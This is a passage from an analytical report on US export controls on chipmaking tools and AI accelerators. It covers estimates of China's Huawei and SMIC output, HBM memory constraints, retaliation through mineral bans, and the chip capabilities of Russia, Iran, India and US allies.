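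Servicing is the most disputed part of the bill. Fedasiuk and Torres warn that continued maintenance could keep China's machines running indefinitely, which would undermine every other restriction. According to the Hindustan Times, the pseudonymous lithography specialist @lithos_graphein (2026) says in *Lithography War* that if ASML had to abandon the roughly 350 machines in China, they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company that could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and study their data.

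The effect of ending service depends on whether the machines would deteriorate faster than Chinese engineers learned to repair them, and no public evidence settles that. Ending service would also make monitoring harder. Engineers who visit a machine twice a year know where it is and whether it is running, and ASML would lose that information.

A ban would affect ordinary chips as well. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres would limit the damage by restricting only machines whose measured performance makes them suitable for advanced chips. That would still cover the NXT:1980i, which can make both ordinary and advanced chips.

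### Allies and retaliation

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on making sure the bill would not pass. IO+ reports that critics in the Netherlands also resent the exceptions the United States makes for its own companies, such as letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. ASML could also face contradictory laws, because China adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

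Supporters reply that the present rules are unfair to American toolmakers, which must stay out of Chinese fabs that their foreign competitors can still supply. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that allies could see unilateral controls as overreach, and they recommend such controls only if diplomacy fails. A deadline of 150 or 240 days gives diplomats a credible threat but little time to negotiate.

China can also retaliate by restricting exports of materials. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, the same month as BIS's equipment rule. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36% of its mined antimony. In April 2025 China placed controls on seven rare earth elements, and it expanded them that October.

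Much of this is on hold. China has suspended the ban on the three minerals until 27 January 2027, and Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that the October 2025 measures are suspended until 10 January. The minerals are still subject to general licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users, as the analyst Bonnie Glaser explained in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). According to The Straits Times, China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

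Fedasiuk and Torres expect China to retaliate against tighter equipment controls, but think letting it keep stockpiling machines would be far worse. ChinaTalk's interview with Brown also raises the possibility that a gradual, long-term restriction would be less likely to provoke another rare-earths crisis. The MATCH Act's deadlines do not allow for a very gradual restriction, however, and if Congress passes it in December, China could respond simply by letting its suspensions expire in January.

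## What states can make without foreign foundries

China already makes AI accelerators without TSMC, but its companies supply only a few percent of the computing power in the world's new AI chips. HBM limits their output more than logic dies do. Russia and Iran, which are under the same American controls, have no fab that could make a modern accelerator.

### SMIC's advanced fabs

SMIC is China's only 7 nm-class foundry (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to a September 2026 Epoch AI report on Huawei by Venkat Somala. That density is between those of TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm processes, and half that of the 3 nm process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Some analysts call N+3 a 5 nm process and others call it 7 nm, so density is a safer basis for comparison than the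 name.

*Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's N+3 process. The circuits were denser than in earlier Chinese chips, but the processor was still much less efficient than foreign ones. Epoch AI expects chips made with SMIC's next process to be about 20% denser, and TSMC's chips to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

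Outsiders have to estimate SMIC's advanced capacity. SemiAnalysis put it at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. It also said that Huawei is building its own fabs, not all of which fall under export controls, so the Chinese total could be higher. SMIC's published results are weak evidence of its advanced capacity. It used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure covers every process it runs, including those for cheap components.

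### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, compared with two of 665 mm² in the 910C, the company's main accelerator in 2025. SMIC probably gets a better yield from the smaller dies. The 950 performs 2,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 8,000, about half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Estimates of how many Ascends Huawei makes differ by a factor of four for 2025 and by more than two for 2026:

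| Who estimated it | How | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Statement in June 2025, covering all Chinese AI chips | 200,000 | – |
| SemiAnalysis, as McGuire cites it | Limited by the HBM available | 200,000–300,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | High end of the public estimates, then growth | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | Double the median case | 800,000 | 2 million |
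| Epoch AI | Memory supply, source by source | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Bloomberg's sources | Huawei's own plans, counted in dies | – | 1.6 million dies, or 800,000 two-die chips |

The two McGuire rows come from *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, the Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, says that Huawei's plan includes dies already in its inventory. Adding the TSMC-made dies to that plan might therefore count them twice.

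The lowest 2025 figures now look too low. Huawei's chairman said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. If each has the full 384 chips, they contain more than 384,000 in total, not counting any chips Huawei sold in smaller systems. Huawei's claim is unverified, and some of the chips date from 2026, but the total fits the middle and upper estimates better than it fits the estimate of 200,000.

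Revenue gives a rough check on the 2026 figure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expected to earn that much from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders already received. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips includes 750,000 of the cheaper 950PR and 430,000 of the 910C. At the prices Chinese buyers paid at the start of the year, about 60,000 and 90,000 yuan respectively, those two models would bring in roughly 84 billion yuan, or $12.4 billion. This leaves out the remaining 320,000 chips, which are 950DTs that Huawei planned to sell only from the fourth quarter. The match with Huawei's forecast gives the figure some support, but it may be partly luck, because large customers probably pay less than the market price.

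### Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon

Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese designers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025. Subtracting Epoch AI's count of 800,000 for Huawei leaves about 850,000 for the other Chinese designers, although the two sources may define an AI chip differently.

Cambricon is the best-known specialist. Its current flagship is the 590, and it has been quoting customers prices for a successor, tentatively called the 690. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects the two companies to dominate Chinese AI servers as Nvidia retreats. Like Google, Alibaba and Baidu design accelerators largely for their own clouds and also sell some to others. Alibaba's chip unit is T-Head and Baidu's is Kunlunxin. ByteDance buys from several suppliers. One of them, Iluvatar CoreX, doubled its planned 2026 deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips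 and gave up some it had meant to keep, according to *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

These companies' past output is a poor guide to what China can make alone, because some of their chips were made abroad. Samsung made Baidu's first Kunlun chips, and The Straits Times cites a source who said that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November 2026. Those that lost access must now turn to SMIC, where the queue was already long. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than its ability to design chips.

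### Why memory limits output

Huawei does not seem to be short of wafers. To make the dies for all 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate, SMIC would need about 5,400 wafers a month at a 40% yield, or about 10,700 at 20%. That is 9 to 18% of the capacity SemiAnalysis estimates for 2026, and the leftover TSMC dies reduce that share further. If 15 other companies still can't get enough wafers, phone chips must take much of the capacity, or SMIC's capacity or yield must be lower than these estimates.

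Memory is much scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. It divides Huawei's 2026 output by the source of the memory:

- 750,000 950PRs use a slower kind of memory, which Epoch AI thinks comes from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT.
- 430,000 910Cs use stockpiled HBM, or HBM smuggled in 2025.
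- 240,000 950DTs use HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC.
- 80,000 950DTs use HBM smuggled in 2026.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part. Epoch AI infers them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products, and calls the result highly speculative. The type of memory in the 950PR is also uncertain. Huawei calls it a proprietary form of HBM, but Epoch AI points out that the chip has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth, and that the memory in a purported photograph is too far from the logic to be HBM.

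The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had sent customers samples of HBM3E, two generations after the HBM2E in Huawei's stockpile, and planned limited production by the end of the year. Its yield was about 20–30%, compared with 70% at SK Hynix, and the samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. XMC's HBM line was still under construction, and nobody had confirmed that it was producing anything. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China only one generation behind, on the basis that CXMT is already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E, but low-yield samples don't support that estimate.

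Prices also suggest that memory is the scarcest input. Huawei's quoted price for the 950DT rose by 20–50% in two months to more than 250,000 yuan, which sources in The Standard attributed to the cost of HBM. They said Chinese companies buy much of their HBM on the grey market for several times what foreign buyers pay. A shortage of logic dies would also raise accelerator prices, but it would not make HBM so expensive.

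### China's share of the world's new computing power

Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips into about 880,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 4% of the 23 million it estimates Nvidia will produce in 2026. McGuire's forecasts are similar, with Huawei at under 3% of Nvidia's computing power in the median case and 4% in the aggressive one.

The table's world total of about 35 million H100-equivalents is based on the assumption that Google, Amazon, AMD and other designers outside China together add half as much computing power as Nvidia.

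| What Huawei uses in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chips with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Those and the 950PR | 500,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| All sources, including stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 880,000 | 4% | 2.5% |

Even if the other Chinese designers matched Huawei, which is unlikely, China's share of world output would be about 5%. Huawei and Cambricon accounted for about 5.5% in 2025 by Epoch AI's figures, so China's share seems to be falling even though the country is making more chips.

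These comparisons use peak speeds, which overstate what Chinese chips can do in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends with Huawei engineers on site, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Peak speeds also understate Chinese chips in another way, because they leave out memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that, by bandwidth, Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM will be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

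China's domestic HBM supply should grow. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT goes from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Huawei could then make about a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM, but Nvidia's output would have grown to nearly 100 million. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with China making 18 times as many HBM wafers as in 2026, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

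### When tools become the limit

As China's memory shortage eases, the weakness of each Chinese chip will matter more. Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia will supply about nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory, up from less than three times. Most of this gap comes from better manufacturing processes and larger packages, and SMIC can't match TSMC's processes without EUV machines.

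China is trying to build its own EUV lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. The machine filled most of a factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had a prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines appeared in 2019. China can go faster because it knows that the approach works and has hired people who have done it before. It would then still have to make dozens of reliable machines, so Epoch AI's view that advanced Chinese lithography will arrive after 2030 seems reasonable.

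Progress on simpler machines is easier to confirm but matters less here. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, relays a Shanghai toolmaker's claim that its "dry" lithography machines have processed more than 10 million wafers. Unlike immersion machines, dry ones can't print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip, but they can take over the coarser ones.

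Huawei's own approach is to stack one logic die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This can double the number of transistors in the same area without a better process. China is strong in packaging, and the United States doesn't restrict most of the bonding tools. But large dies are much harder to stack than small ones. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect density where 70% of phone-sized dies work, about half of two-die phone stacks would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would. Huawei plans to use the technique in phone chips first and in an Ascend chip only in 2030.

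The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei has moved the launch of the first Ascend 960 from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. The earlier launch would give Huawei a better chip sooner, but it would not give the company more memory to put in its chips.

### America's licences and Beijing's limits

China could also add to its computing power by importing chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this easier in January 2026. The agency had by default refused licences to export advanced AI chips to China and Macau. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits admit Nvidia's H200 but exclude its newer Blackwell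 data-centre GPUs.

The exporter must meet several conditions:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for chips because of the exports, and the exports must not take foundry capacity away from them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its remote users, and the applicant must list those linked to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
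- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

The policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must be shipped there first to qualify. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published. A custom accelerator that its owner never sells would probably not qualify, and Google's Ironwood exceeds the TPP limit anyway. The November 2026 rule appears to have kept this case-by-case review, since A&O Shearman still describes it.

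Few H200s seem to have reached China. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. The United States had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for export by May 2026. If they had all been H200s and had all arrived, they would have matched Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire 2026 output.

Beijing is probably the main reason. It waited several months before letting Chinese companies order the H200, and then allowed orders only from particular institutions for particular uses. It has also pushed data centres to use Chinese chips. Beijing remained restrictive even after Washington offered the H200, which suggests that it wants to protect Chinese chipmakers' sales more than to bargain for better chips. McGuire, however, considers China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. The restrictions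 hurt Chinese AI developers, who still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training.

### Do the controls hold China back or build up its industry?

McGuire argues that the controls are working. Huawei can't get the tools to improve its chips or the memory to make many of them, so it falls further behind each year while Chinese demand grows. He estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. On this view, selling chips gives away the United States' one big advantage, since China matches or exceeds it in data, researchers and electricity.

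Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won otherwise. James says SMIC has a captive AI market. The company's net profit in the second quarter of 2026 was $479 million, nearly triple that of a year earlier, and Chinese customers supplied 90.8% of its revenue in the third quarter. Observers quoted by Global Times think the move to Chinese chips is now irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 for similar reasons, though he also wanted to sell chips in China.

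Much of this evidence fits both positions. McGuire measures China's share of world computing power, while the critics measure the size and income of its chip industry. An industry can grow quickly from a small base while its share of world output falls. Their real disagreement is over whether China would be closer to self-sufficiency in ten years if it had been free to buy foreign chips and tools all along.

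Not all of the recent growth is due to the controls. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules. CXMT earned 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 mainly because memory was scarce and expensive everywhere. It can now spend that money on HBM, and would have earned much of it without any American restrictions. The critics have a stronger case about demand for accelerators. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance bought Nvidia chips while they could, and bought Huawei chips in large numbers only after American controls, and later Beijing's limits, restricted their purchases from Nvidia.

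The best test of whether China can make AI chips in volume without foreign parts will come in 2027, once its stockpiles of those parts are gone. If Huawei sells well over a million Ascend chips that year, and teardowns show SMIC dies and CXMT memory in them, the controls will have failed to prevent a substantial independent industry. If output drops, or teardowns still show Korean memory, China's recent volumes will have depended on parts it bought or smuggled earlier.

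It is harder to show that the controls *caused* an independent industry to develop. Analysts could compare tools that the United States and its allies restrict with similar tools that they don't. If Chinese toolmakers gained customers much faster in the restricted categories, the controls probably helped them. Free access to the H200 would similarly have shown whether Chinese companies still wanted Ascends when they had a choice, but Beijing's limits on orders prevent that test for now.

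### What a state can do with few or weak chips

A small share of world output can be enough for many military purposes. A drone that recognises targets might use a small processor such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, which has a TPP of about 400, a quarter of the lowest threshold in the American controls. Missiles, radars and satellites often use much older chips, because designers keep proven parts for decades and chips made with some older processes withstand radiation better.

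The small numbers of chips that missiles need are easy to make or store. Suppose a country builds 1,000 missiles a year and each needs ten processors of 50 mm². Ten years' supply is 100,000 chips. At an 80% yield, that would take about 95 wafers, which fit in four boxes of 25. No estimate of national capacity is precise enough to reveal an order of that size.

China could also supply a modest military data centre. Ten thousand accelerators like the Ascend 950 need 20,000 good dies, or about 350 wafers at a 40% yield. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's advanced lines start that many wafers in a few hours. The chips would also need about 40,000 HBM stacks, less than half a percent of what China had stockpiled. A government that gave the army first claim on supplies could meet this need even if its commercial AI companies faced shortages.

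BIS's military case for the controls is therefore strongest where an army would need very large models or a lot of computing power to run them. The controls can hardly stop a country like China from putting AI into individual weapons, but they may limit how many military tasks it can use its most advanced models for at once.

A state can also compensate for weak chips by using more of them. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading 2020 language model, on Nvidia V100s, which TSMC made on a 12 nm process. About eight V100s match one H100 on 16-bit operations, but they draw 2,400 watts at full load, compared with 700 for the H100. SMIC's 14 nm process could produce chips roughly in the V100's class, so a state limited to older nodes could repeat much of what AI developers did around 2020 if it had the memory chips.

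Huawei applies the same idea to newer chips. By common estimates, its CloudMatrix system of 384 Ascend 910Cs has less than twice the computing power of an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs and draws nearly four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so this is less of a problem there than it would be in most countries. However, the efficiency losses grow as systems get larger. Huawei's next system links up to 8,192 chips. Epoch AI explains that the system can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so its performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on closely connected chips.

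Stockpiles also let a state keep making chips after it loses foreign supplies. The TSMC dies from 2023 and 2024 and the HBM bought before December 2024 supported Ascend production for about two years after China lost access to both. Lithography machines last much longer. A control on materials or parts may therefore have little visible effect at first, and an analyst who judged it after one year could wrongly conclude that it had failed.

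### Russia, Iran, India and America's allies

Few other states have anything like China's chip industry. The table compares what some of them can make at home or are building. The entries describe each state's most advanced logic process and leave out many smaller plants.

| State | Logic chips | HBM | Effect of American controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 90 nm in volume | None | Blocks legal access to foreign accelerators and foundries |
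| Iran | No commercial fab for modern logic | None | The same |
| India | 180 nm at a government laboratory; a commercial fab planned for 28 nm and older | None | Light |
| Germany | 16/12 nm planned at a TSMC-led fab in Dresden | None | None in practice |
| Japan | 2 nm planned at Rapidus | Micron makes memory there | None in practice |
| South Korea | 2 nm at Samsung | SK Hynix and Samsung | None in practice |

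Russia designed its Baikal and Elbrus processors but relied on TSMC to make them until 2022, when Taiwan and the United States cut off supplies after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's largest chipmaker, Mikron, can't make them because its technology is several generations behind what the designs need. The controls make it expensive and difficult for Russia to build a large AI data centre, but they haven't stopped it from building missiles and drones with ordinary foreign chips bought through third countries. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, counted at least 450 foreign-made components in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems.

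Iran is in a similar position, with even less industry. Restrictions on chipmaking tools matter little for either country, because neither could equip and run an advanced fab soon even if it could buy the machines. Controls on finished accelerators and checks on intermediaries matter much more. China could supply both countries with accelerators instead, and Huawei is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but Huawei has few chips to spare while they are scarce in China.

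Money, experience and time limit India far more than export controls do. The United States places India in Country Group A:5, so an Indian designer can qualify as an authorized designer and order accelerators from TSMC. India has many chip engineers but no advanced fab, and the one that Tata is building with the Taiwanese foundry Powerchip is for 28 nm and older processes.

South Korea is the American ally best able to make a complete accelerator. Samsung can supply the logic, the HBM and the packaging, and Korean companies such as Rebellions already design AI chips. But Samsung depends on foreign tools. Japan and Germany are only now adding advanced logic fabs, mostly with foreign technology or partners.

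The American rules don't prevent these allies from expanding, but they would give Washington considerable power over them in a dispute, since the foreign direct product rule already applies to their fabs. For now, the equipment controls constrain China most, because it is the only restricted country with enough engineers, money and existing fabs to use the machines it can't buy.
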